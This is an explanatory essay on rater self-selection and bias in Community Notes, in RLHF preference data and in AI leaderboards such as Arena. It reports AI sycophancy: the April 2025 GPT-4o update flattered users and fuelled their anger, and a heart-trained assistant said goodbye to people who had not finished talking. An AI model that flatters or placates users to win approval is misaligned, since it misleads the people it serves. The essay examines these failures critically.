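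The way the researchers identified opponents adds to the uncertainty. They described each rater's views with 200 numbers, although the average rater in that analysis had given only 85 ratings. They also fitted these numbers to the same ratings they later analysed, so someone's objection to a note could help classify that person as an opponent of its writer. The surge of ratings after display is a more secure finding because it doesn't depend on this classification.

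### Speed and a balanced group of raters

Waiting for a balanced group of raters delays notes. Mohammadi and colleagues cite one study in which notes took an average of 15 hours to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. A note that halves a post's further spread would prevent 10% of the total spread if it appeared at that point, and 25% if it appeared when the post had reached half its audience.

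The first raters' viewpoints strongly affect how long a note waits for enough ratings from both sides. Suppose a note needs at least three from each. If raters are equally likely to come from either side, the first ten have an 89% chance of including enough of each. If only a fifth of raters come from one side, the chance is 32%, even if the note is just as good.

X holds back notes with polarised early ratings. When a note first qualifies as Helpful, a separate model also predicts whether it will lose that status, and if so, X keeps the note hidden while it collects more ratings. These rules should reduce the number of notes that appear briefly and then vanish, but they mainly delay notes on political subjects, where early raters are most likely to disagree.

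Some well-supported notes on divisive subjects never appear. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes claims that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claims. Both people and AI systems proposed notes, but none qualified. Allowing more time for ratings doesn't help if one side will never rate a note as helpful.

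X is trying to show notes sooner when early ratings agree. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, links public criticism of slow notes to a new scoring method that X began testing in November 2025. In 2026 X also began showing some notes early to a limited group of users in the United States. These notes are still collecting ratings, but they must already have strongly positive ones from people with different perspectives.

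Suppose X previewed a note if the first three raters from each side all found it helpful. A note that 90% of contributors on each side would find helpful has a 53% chance of passing, compared with 1.6% for a note that only half would find helpful. This strict early test can therefore separate good notes from mediocre ones quite well if the raters are typical of their side. But if people who like the mediocre note are quicker to rate it, so that 75% of early raters on each side find it helpful, its chance of passing rises to 18%. Requiring support from both sides doesn't prevent this error, because the early raters on both sides are unusually favourable.

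Ratings surge after a note is displayed normally, and previews could also make that surge happen earlier. The post author's supporters would then rate the note sooner, when it has fewer other ratings to balance theirs. X could measure this effect by previewing a random selection of notes and comparing how often previewed and unpreviewed notes eventually earn and keep a Helpful status.

### AI-written notes and the supply of raters

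Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes, but only people can rate them. Miller and colleagues report that a year later, the number of notes earning Helpful status each day had grown by 86%, with help from AI writers. SpaceXAI, the company behind X, built the largest of these, Community Writer, using its Grok models. In June 2026, Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful.

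More notes need more ratings, unless writers become better at proposing notes that succeed. Community Writer received 22% of all ratings, and other writers' notes received nearly four times as many ratings for each Helpful note. This doesn't prove that Community Writer's notes are four times as good, because it avoids many posts where a note is unlikely to succeed and deletes its own notes if their early ratings are poor.

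The deletion rule gives early raters a lot of influence. Community Writer checks its notes' ratings every minute and can delete a note after only three ratings if its model predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. Otherwise it waits for at least five. The model considers raters' viewpoints and the reasons they gave, so it uses more information than a simple majority vote would. But a deleted note collects no more ratings, so mistaken deletions are hard to discover. Leaving up a random sample of notes due for deletion would show how many recover.

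The system also saves ratings by choosing which posts to write notes about. A filter keeps only 17% of the posts in the largest feed of candidates. Before filtering, that feed includes 73% of the posts on which human-written notes became Helpful. Afterwards it includes 56%, so the filter discards nearly a quarter of the feed's posts that are known to have supported a successful note.

X's quotas encourage this caution. X sets an AI writer's daily limit by subtracting its Not Helpful notes from its Helpful ones and dividing by the number of notes that count towards the total. A writer at 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one at 20% may submit 500. Good notes on divisive subjects often fail to win agreement, so a writer that takes on those subjects may lose the ability to submit many notes on others. Community Writer's training reinforces the effect, since it learns partly from what past raters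 found helpful. The preferences of people who chose to rate thus influence which notes later raters see.

AI writers may still leave contributors better off. Among posts with a Helpful note in June 2026, 42% had no proposed note by a person, so many of them might otherwise have had no note at all. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw no need for an alternative. The figure doesn't show whether AI notes took attention away from human-written notes that would also have been rated Helpful. To find out, X could hide AI notes from a random group of contributors and see whether they rate more human-written notes or just rate fewer notes overall.

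### Meta's version

Meta first built its Community Notes on X's open-source software. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) describes a scoring system that now measures helpfulness and consensus separately and combines them into one score. Helpfulness is the number of Helpful ratings from contributors who have rated a minimum number of notes. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, people who have disagreed in the past must still agree that a note is helpful before it appears.

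Meta's requirements for joining are similar to X's, but in September 2025 it began testing a version that lets anyone rate a note. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* reports that by then, over 70,000 contributors had written about 15,000 notes, and Meta had published 6% of them. This change could bring in people who would never sign up as contributors. But the scoring system needs a rating history to tell whether two people usually disagree, and occasional raters don't have one. If Meta applies the same minimum to them, their ratings won't count towards helpfulness until they have rated enough notes, and by then they may resemble the regular contributors.

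## Preference data used to train AI models

Ratings of a chatbot's answers can change what it writes in future, whereas Community Notes ratings help decide which notes X shows. The aggregator for chatbot ratings is another AI model, which learns from them and then scores answers that nobody has rated. A bias in who rated can therefore spread to new questions, while a biased star rating affects only one product.

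### From a choice to a training signal

Developers usually train AI models on preference data through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes its three stages. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers that get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

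Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%. Training uses people's choices to estimate the rewards, so if people choose A over B 65% of the time, the reward model learns to score A higher by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. The formula has no term for who made the choices.

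The last stage can turn a modest majority into a near-certainty. In theory, it leaves the language model writing each answer with a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model starts out equally likely to write A or B, and β is 0.1, a 65% majority for A leads it to write A 99.8% of the time. Getting the size of a reward difference slightly wrong may therefore matter little, but getting its sign wrong matters a great deal.

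### Who can rate and what they see first

Developers get preference data from paid annotators, from votes on public forums and from optional buttons inside the chatbot.

| Source | Who can rate | What they see first | What the data contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | People the developer recruits | A question and competing answers, usually without other people's ratings | A judgment on nearly every assigned item |
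| Forum votes | Any member who opens the thread | A list of comments, often with public scores | Votes on whatever members happened to read |
| Thumbs or heart buttons | Anyone using the chatbot | Usually one answer, in their own conversation | Clicks on a small share of answers |

Paid annotators leave the fewest gaps in the ratings because the developer decides what they rate. But they chose to sign up for the work, and their judgments may differ from those of ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to use reactions from people who chat with Meta's AI assistant. People who use feedback buttons normally can't see how others rated an answer, so herding is unlikely. But they rarely click, and only about one in a thousand of the Meta assistant's messages gets a heart.

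### Votes on older and newer comments

Older forum comments tend to get more votes because more people have had the chance to read them. Imagine a thread with 1,000 readers. All of them see the first comment, and 10% vote it up, so it gets 100 votes. A second comment arrives after 600 readers have left, and 15% of the remaining 400 vote it up, so it gets only 60 votes despite being more popular with the people who saw it. If the forum lists comments by score, the gap may widen, because late readers might never scroll down to the second one.

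The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments for training reward models, and it handles this problem with a rule about time. One comment counts as preferred to another only if it has a higher score and is no older. (One line of the documentation states the rule backwards, but the rest of the documentation makes the intended version clear.)

The rule removes the advantage of a longer time on the page, since a newer comment can't have won that way. The pair in the example would not enter the dataset, because the older comment has more votes. The pair would qualify only if more than a quarter of the second comment's 400 readers voted it up, which would be over 2.5 times the first comment's rate.

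A newer comment that gets a few lucky votes may still rise to the top of the page and end up with more readers than the older ones. Voters can also see the scores, and the Stanford researchers warn of herding, citing the planted-vote experiment by Muchnik and colleagues. They add that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. Each comment needs a score of only 2, so a newer comment with 3 points counts as preferred to an older one with 2.

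The rule discards every pair in which the older comment scored higher. Some of those older comments scored higher only because they had a head start, but others really were better. In the remaining pairs, the preferred comment is always the newer one unless both appeared at the same moment, so anything typical of late comments will look like something voters want.

For example, suppose that 30% of newer comments and 10% of older ones refer to other people's answers, and that voters don't care either way. When only one comment in a pair does this, it will be the newer, "preferred" comment 79% of the time. A reward model could learn from this to favour answers that mention other answers.

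Testing the reward model on fresh pairs from the same dataset wouldn't expose the mistake, because the same rule selected them. The Stanford researchers report that one model picks the preferred comment 72–73% of the time, but it could be doing so partly by recognising late comments. A cleaner dataset would compare comments posted within a minute or two of each other, whether the earlier or later one scored higher, but it would have far fewer pairs.

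### How the mix of raters can reverse a reward

An unrepresentative group of raters can also cause a reward model to score the wrong answer higher. This could happen if a new chatbot's early users like that answer more than other people do and also vote more.

| Group | Share of votes | Share of population | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early users | 70% | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone else | 30% | 80% | 30% |

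In the pooled votes, support for A is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 65%. In the population it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 40%, so 60% of people prefer B. The reward model scores A 0.62 above B, when it should score it 0.41 below. With the same β as before, the trained chatbot writes A 99.8% of the time. If it had been trained on votes in the population's proportions, it would have written B 98% of the time.

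The early users here vote about nine times as often per person as everyone else, but A would still win if they voted only three times as often. The developer could correct the result by reweighting the votes if it knew which group each vote came from, but according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, datasets don't reliably identify the raters.

When raters choose between two answers, changing the mix of two groups can reverse the result only if most of one group prefers one answer and most of the other group prefers the other. If 55% of the other users had preferred A, B could not have won with any mix of the two groups. So the mix of raters should matter less for arithmetic, where an answer is either right or wrong, than for tone, length or politics.

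When there are three or more answers, a change in who rates them can change which one a reward model scores highest, even if the majority preference between the top two stays the same. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a reward model trained on mixed raters in effect uses the Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an answer for every alternative it beats. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B gets the highest reward although most raters prefer A to B. If the first group grows to 70% of raters, A wins 70% of its comparisons and B wins 65%, so A gets the highest reward.

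### Asking a wider range of people

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied how much the choice of raters matters. They paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to chat with 21 language models. They set quotas for countries and regions, and the British and American samples roughly matched the census. Participants wrote their own opening question, saw up to four answers from different models and rated each on a slider. They couldn't see the resulting number or anyone else's ratings. The study collected 8,011 conversations, many of them about values or controversial subjects.

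The models' ranking depended on who was rating. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the regional groups were much smaller than the full sample. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores of the top ten models overlapped heavily.

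The choice of raters also affected which questions the data covered. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more than people in any other region. Some models did better on certain subjects, so regional differences in how the models ranked could come partly from what people asked. But people from different backgrounds also rated answers differently when they asked nearly the same question.

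Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people, took each group's favourite model and looked up how the wider population had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 American men also tended to pick models that the US population liked less than the ones picked by representative groups of 100.

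In one result, however, groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than equally large representative groups, but worse for people who weren't white. This may be because members of a narrower group agree more, so chance affects their choice less, and white Americans' preferences were close enough to the national average for this to outweigh the bias. A small representative sample is not always the most accurate, and a better average result can hide a worse result for a minority.

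No choice would have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model among Americans had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three others. The simulation only chose between existing models. Training a new model on each group's ratings could produce larger differences, because training exaggerates majorities, but PRISM didn't test this. PRISM also didn't remove self-selection completely, because all the participants were English speakers who had signed up for paid online studies.

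### Who clicks and when

Optional feedback can badly misrepresent how satisfied users are. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a chatbot for which only 34% of feedback was positive, although an estimated 83% of its answers were good. If both figures are right, dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to leave feedback as satisfied ones. In the paper's simulations, the plain average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points.

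A gap that large does not necessarily harm training. If dissatisfied users are 9.5 times as likely as satisfied users to click, whatever the answer, an answer that satisfies 83% of people gets 34% thumbs-up and one that satisfies 70% gets 20%, so the better answer still ranks higher. The imbalance lowers every answer's score on the reward scale by the same amount, ln(9.5), and only differences between answers affect what the chatbot learns. Problems arise when some kinds of answer attract more clicks than others for reasons other than quality.

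Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that people often copy a useful factual answer but rarely copy part of a friendly conversation, however much they enjoy it. The paper's model treats a copy as the product of two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the user liked the answer and one for whether they were disposed to act.

Suppose a request can be answered with either a finished paragraph or an explanation of how to write one. The paragraph satisfies 60% of users, and half of those copy it, so its copy rate is 30%. The explanation satisfies 80%, but only one in twenty of those copies it, so its copy rate is 4%. A reward model trained with every uncopied answer labelled a failure will strongly favour the paragraph. Wang and colleagues tested their remedy on copying data simulated from existing ratings, so the size of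 this bias in real logs remains uncertain.

The hearts that people give Meta's assistant show a similar pattern. Han and colleagues found that hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. People often used them to say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and gave it some weight in training the assistant, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the assistant.

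| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The assistant trained with the higher weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished talking. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The score on the separate helpfulness reward fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one.

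This distortion can arise even if the users who click are typical. If every user gave hearts equally often, but mostly when saying goodbye, the reward model would still learn to score goodbyes higher. Recruiting a more representative set of users wouldn't fix this, because the bias is in when they click.

The reward model predicted hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the rate of hearts from real users across ten versions of the assistant. But a 28% rise in that rate was from about 1.0 to 1.28 hearts per thousand messages, so the figures provide little evidence of how people felt about the other 998 or 999 messages.

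Hearts could also affect who provides later feedback. Han and colleagues found that people whose heart rate was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week. If training makes the assistant more appealing to people who give hearts, and those people stay, a growing share of the feedback will come from them. The study didn't test for this form of selection feedback.

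### What people praise and correct in conversation

Users also give feedback in what they type, for instance by thanking a chatbot or pointing out an error. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied this feedback in two public collections of chats, neither of which comes from a random sample of chatbot users. People in the LMSYS collection were mainly trying out and comparing models, while those in WildChat got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations.

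Praise was rare, and most feedback was negative. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, compared with 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. One likely reason is that people who got what they wanted had already left, with no sign in the log that they were satisfied.

Praise meant different things in the two collections. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were better written than average, which suggests that people were rewarding good answers to clear requests. In LMSYS, they were worse written than average, and many came from people who were trying to get a model to break its rules and praised it when it did. In both collections, praised answers followed slightly more toxic requests. The differences were small, and the AI classifier that identified the feedback made many mistakes, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Still, a developer who trained on all praise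 could reward harmful answers.

Liu and colleagues found that using the content of complaints improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) report more encouraging results in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. A large model given users' complaints from real chats fixed the problem in 89% of cases, compared with 70% when it had to improve the answer without seeing the complaint. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. Another AI model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments on these real chats agreed only weakly with human ones, so the exact size of the improvements is uncertain.

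A complaint that helps one person may not apply to others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe, then says it should be vegan. They used an AI model to sort the complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If vegans are more likely than other people to ask for changes, training on all complaints would push everybody's recipes towards vegan ones. Filtering out personal requests reduces this risk, but it can't recover the views of people who said nothing.

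### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

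Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. The company also listed changes to memory and the use of fresher data as possible contributors, and it didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward.

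Before release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it largely because of those results and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

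The episode is good evidence that what people approve of in the moment can differ from what serves them well, but much weaker evidence about self-selection. OpenAI didn't say who had clicked, how often, or whether their preferences differed from those of users who never clicked. The trial weakly suggests that self-selection wasn't the main problem, because OpenAI's trials also look at usage patterns, which don't depend on clicking a button. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier research that found a preference for agreement in existing datasets of human choices, so people can favor flattery even without a thumbs button.

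An experiment could separate the two explanations. OpenAI could ask a random sample of users to rate their latest answer, train one reward model on those ratings and another on voluntary clicks, and compare how much each favours flattery. If both favour it equally, a more representative group of raters wouldn't help, and OpenAI would need to ask a different question, such as whether the advice still seemed good a week later. If only the model trained on voluntary clicks favours it, self-selection is the cause. Users could still refuse to answer, so the test would work only if most of them took part.

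### Annotators who change as they work

Paid annotators may judge hundreds of items, and their standards can drift as they get tired, bored or more experienced. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the effect of repetitive labelling on people's preferences as an open question. The best available evidence comes from related tasks.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of short texts in several batches. At first, they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average. By the sixth and seventh batches, the average had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9, with the clearest increases for two of the three. The study treats long runs as a sign that people were labelling automatically. Agreement between annotators also fell most steeply in the later batches.

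However, runs of the same label can also lengthen without fatigue. If three equally common labels appear in random order, runs average 1.5 texts. If one label accounts for 60% of the texts and the others for 20% each, runs average 1.8, even when everyone is paying full attention. The drop in agreement makes fatigue more plausible, but a proper test would require showing the same texts early to some people and late to others.

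Recent items can also influence the next judgment. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported tending to score texts as less subjective after several highly subjective ones in a row. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so this effect would add to disagreement without consistently lowering the scores of particular texts.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows the value of random order most clearly. Two people judged whether certain contrasting phrases in research papers were annoying. For papers from 2026, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. If each batch had contained a different group of papers, the second group would have looked nearly twice as annoying.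 Because the order was random, the change affected all groups alike.

Comparing two answers side by side gives similar protection, since a rater who has become harsher will be harsher on both. It doesn't help if the rater's taste changes. Someone who grows tired of reading may start to prefer shorter answers, and if most annotators do the same, the reward model will learn to score short answers higher than fresh readers would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could likewise shift many annotators in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have no data on it yet.

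Ordinary inconsistency is different from drift. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, people would agree with themselves at that rate if each had a stable preference but followed it only 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Random slips at that rate would shrink a 65% majority to 59% but wouldn't reverse it, whereas an unrepresentative mix of raters can.

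Removing inconsistent raters can change whose opinions count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one PRISM participant had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, the less consistent half of raters gave scores 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

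Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't just random noise, because inconsistent raters also tend to give more permissive ratings. But careless ratings could produce the same pattern. Random positions on the scale average about 50, so if most of the requests deserve a higher score, careless raters will look permissive. Removing the inconsistent raters would make the data more accurate if they were careless, but less representative if they do hold more permissive views. Asking them again with more time and clearer instructions would help show which is true.

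Preference data can also become outdated within months. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot whose developers retrained its reward model as new comparisons arrived. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 matched human choices in 72.5% of September's comparisons but only 57.5% of December's (guessing would give 50%). After retraining on all the data up to December, it matched human choices in 74.2% of comparisons from both months.

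Results improved on December's data without getting worse on September's, so people had probably not reversed their preferences. More likely, the conversations and the chatbot's answers had changed, and the early comparisons didn't cover the new ones. If a chatbot keeps changing, even a perfectly representative set of early raters may provide little information about the answers that later users will see.

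## AI leaderboards built on volunteers' votes

Volunteers' comparisons of chatbot answers are also used to rank finished AI models. The best known of these rankings comes from Arena, a website launched by the research group LMSYS in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later called LMArena. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

### How Arena collects votes

A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two randomly chosen models, whose names Arena hides. The visitor can pick either answer, declare a tie or say that both are bad. Arena then reveals the names, and according to its *FAQ*, only votes cast before this count towards the ranking. Voters therefore can't follow a model's reputation unless they recognise its style, so herding should be much weaker than with star ratings.

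If the visitor continues the conversation, Arena picks two new models and gives both the answer that just won. Visitors can vote as often as they like. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, reports one session with 118 votes.

People choose whether to visit Arena, what to ask and whether to vote, and these choices shape the data. Arena's public data don't include voters' ages, countries or jobs, so outsiders can't easily compare voters with chatbot users in general, though the prompts give some clues. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of the prompts were in English, and about a quarter involved coding. Even two groups with identical tastes could produce different rankings if one mostly asked for code and the other for poems.

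Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) point out in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* that people's decisions about whether to vote further filter whose preferences are counted. Suppose 1,000 people each see a confident answer and a cautious one, and half prefer each. If 30% of those who prefer the confident answer vote, but only 20% of the others do, the votes split 150 to 100. On Arena's scale, that would put the confident model 70 points ahead, although the full group is evenly split. Arena's total of 700 million conversations can't be used to work out how many people decline to vote, because many conversations never offer a vote.

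These filters matter more if people want different things from a chatbot. Fradkin and colleagues fitted a model of users' tastes to 115,396 English-language votes. It predicted that 53% of users would do better with a model other than the one best for the average user. But the predicted gain was modest. A system that gave each user their best model would win 55% of comparisons with one that gave everyone the same model.

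### Elo ratings and the order of votes

Arena first used Elo ratings, a system for ranking chess players that updates after every game. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the vote, A's rating changes by K × (result − prediction), where the result is 1 if A wins and 0 if A loses, and K is the step size. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

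Suppose two equally good models start at 1000, K is 32, and they play each other twice, winning one game each. The formula gives each model a 50% chance of winning the first game, so the winner gains 16 points and rises to 1016, while the loser falls to 984. The formula now gives the lower-rated model a 45.4% chance of winning the second game, so when it wins, it gains 32 × 0.546, or 17.5 points. The model that won first ends at 998.5 and the other at 1001.5 only because of the order of their wins.

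The Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use, instead finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once. Here each AI model won one of two games, so Bradley–Terry ranks them equal regardless of which won first.

A gap of three points is trivial, but Elo ratings keep fluctuating no matter how many votes arrive. If two equal models keep playing each other with K at 32, the effect of any one game on the gap between them halves about every seven games. The ratings therefore effectively depend on the last few dozen results, and the gap is typically off by about 76 points from its true value of zero. With K at 4 it is typically off by only about 26 points, but an early error takes about 60 games to halve. By contrast, the typical error of a Bradley–Terry fit shrinks with more games. For n games between the same two models, it is about 347/√n points, or 35 after 100 games and 11 after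 1,000.

LMSYS ran into this trade-off when it tried to tune K. It then shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and combined the resulting Elo ratings. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), this made the scores stable, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they still included the scatter from updating ratings one vote at a time.

In December 2023 LMSYS switched Chatbot Arena from Elo ratings to the Bradley–Terry model. Elo ratings follow chess players as they improve, and clubs around the world can update them separately. Arena has less need for these features because all its votes are in one place and most of its models don't change. The two methods gave similar average scores and almost the same ranking, so the main benefit of the switch was a better estimate of how precise each score was.

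### When the voters change

Shuffling the votes doesn't change the result of a Bradley–Terry fit, but collecting votes on the same models in a different month would. Suppose spring voters prefer an old model to a reference model 60% of the time, and Arena then retires the old model. By autumn the voters have changed and would be evenly split between those two. A new model is added and beats the reference model 55% of the time. The fit puts the old model 70 points above the reference and the new one 35 points above it, so the old model ranks higher even though the autumn voters would probably prefer the new one.

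LMSYS may have seen this effect in 2023, when it began to score two versions of GPT-4 separately. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that corresponds to a 57% win rate for the March version. But the two were never on Arena at the same time, because the June version replaced the March one. LMSYS suggested that the audience might have changed, that the March version might have benefited from never being compared with newer models, or that people really preferred it.

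To find out, LMSYS brought the March version back. After 1,000 new votes, it was still doing well against other models. A score based on 1,000 votes has a margin of error of about 22 points, so a fall of 49 points would probably have been visible. This suggests that voters really did prefer the March version, although LMSYS published only win rates at that stage, not a new score.

### Rankings by language

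In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) split 37,109 Arena votes on 23 models by whether the prompt was in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. For each pair of models, they calculated the probability that two language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their votes, would prefer different models. For the five most disputed pairs, this probability was between 42% and 47%.

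The reversal rates depend on how evenly the votes are divided between disagreeing groups, not on how strongly those groups disagree. In the most disputed pair, English-language voters preferred Claude Opus 4 and the other three groups preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash. English-language voters cast 54 of the 86 votes and the others cast 32, so the reversal rate was 2 × 54/86 × 32/86, or 47%. The rate would have been the same if each group had only narrowly favored its preferred model.

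The numbers of votes are also tiny, and the Chinese preference is based on only five votes. If everyone thought the two models equally good, the three smaller groups would still all disagree with the English majority about one time in eight. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a search for the most disputed pairs could easily find several such cases by chance.

Khalaf and colleagues have better evidence from votes they set aside for testing. They used maximal lotteries, which pick a model at random to answer each request, with probabilities set so that no single model would beat the mixture on average. With all votes pooled, the lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. A version designed to protect the least satisfied language group split its choices among that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

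On the test votes, the second lottery did better in the least satisfied group and slightly worse in the most satisfied groups. This result would be unlikely if the language differences were only noise. The same approach also helped the least satisfied group on HUMAINE, a leaderboard that records voters' ethnic groups.

English speakers cast 71% of the votes in the Arena sample, so they largely decide the overall ranking. As with reward models, a different mix of voters could reverse a close result even if no one changed their mind. People who write in different languages may also ask about different things, so language itself may not explain the differences between groups.

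### What two votes can change

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's winner. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking to check whether the winner changed. They applied this method to several AI leaderboards and, for comparison, to sports results.

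| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena (web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert voters) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it moved from second place to first, overtaking another version of GPT-4. (One sentence in the paper gives the two versions in the opposite order.)

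Surprising results have the most influence in a Bradley–Terry fit. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss moves its score nine times as far as a win does. Even so, a single vote has little effect. For a model with 5,000 votes that was expected to win two-thirds of them, removing two losses would raise its score by about 0.3 points, while the margin of error would be about 10 points. The top two models were therefore practically tied, and almost any change in the voters could have reversed their order.

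The basketball result supports this reading. Removing 17 of more than 100,000 NBA games is enough to change the top team, and careless voting can't be the cause because the games aren't decided by votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is sturdier because it uses expert voters and 80 carefully designed questions. But it also has only six models, which may leave wider gaps between their scores, and they found that wider gaps make a ranking harder to overturn. Testing the experts' contribution would require giving experts and volunteers the same answers to compare.

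The search also picks the votes whose removal does the most damage, and removing two at random would almost never have the same effect. Deliberate interference is a more realistic threat. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking.

### Private tests and the best of many scores

Companies can test versions of a model on Arena under code names before releasing it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 2 million votes and 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. A company could test many versions, release the one with the best score and leave the other scores unpublished.

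This raises scores even if every version is equally good. With 1,000 votes each, the typical error in a score is about 11 points. The highest-scoring of 27 identical versions will on average be about twice that much too high, so the company would gain about 22 points by chance.

In its reply, Arena estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation for 50 identical versions gives about 14 points, so this estimate is plausible. Arena also objected to a simulated boost of more than 100 points because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves. A gain that large would require real differences between the versions.

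The part of a score due to luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If the 3,000 test votes still count, an 11-point boost falls to 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to about 1 point after 27,000. Leaving out the test votes would remove the boost immediately.

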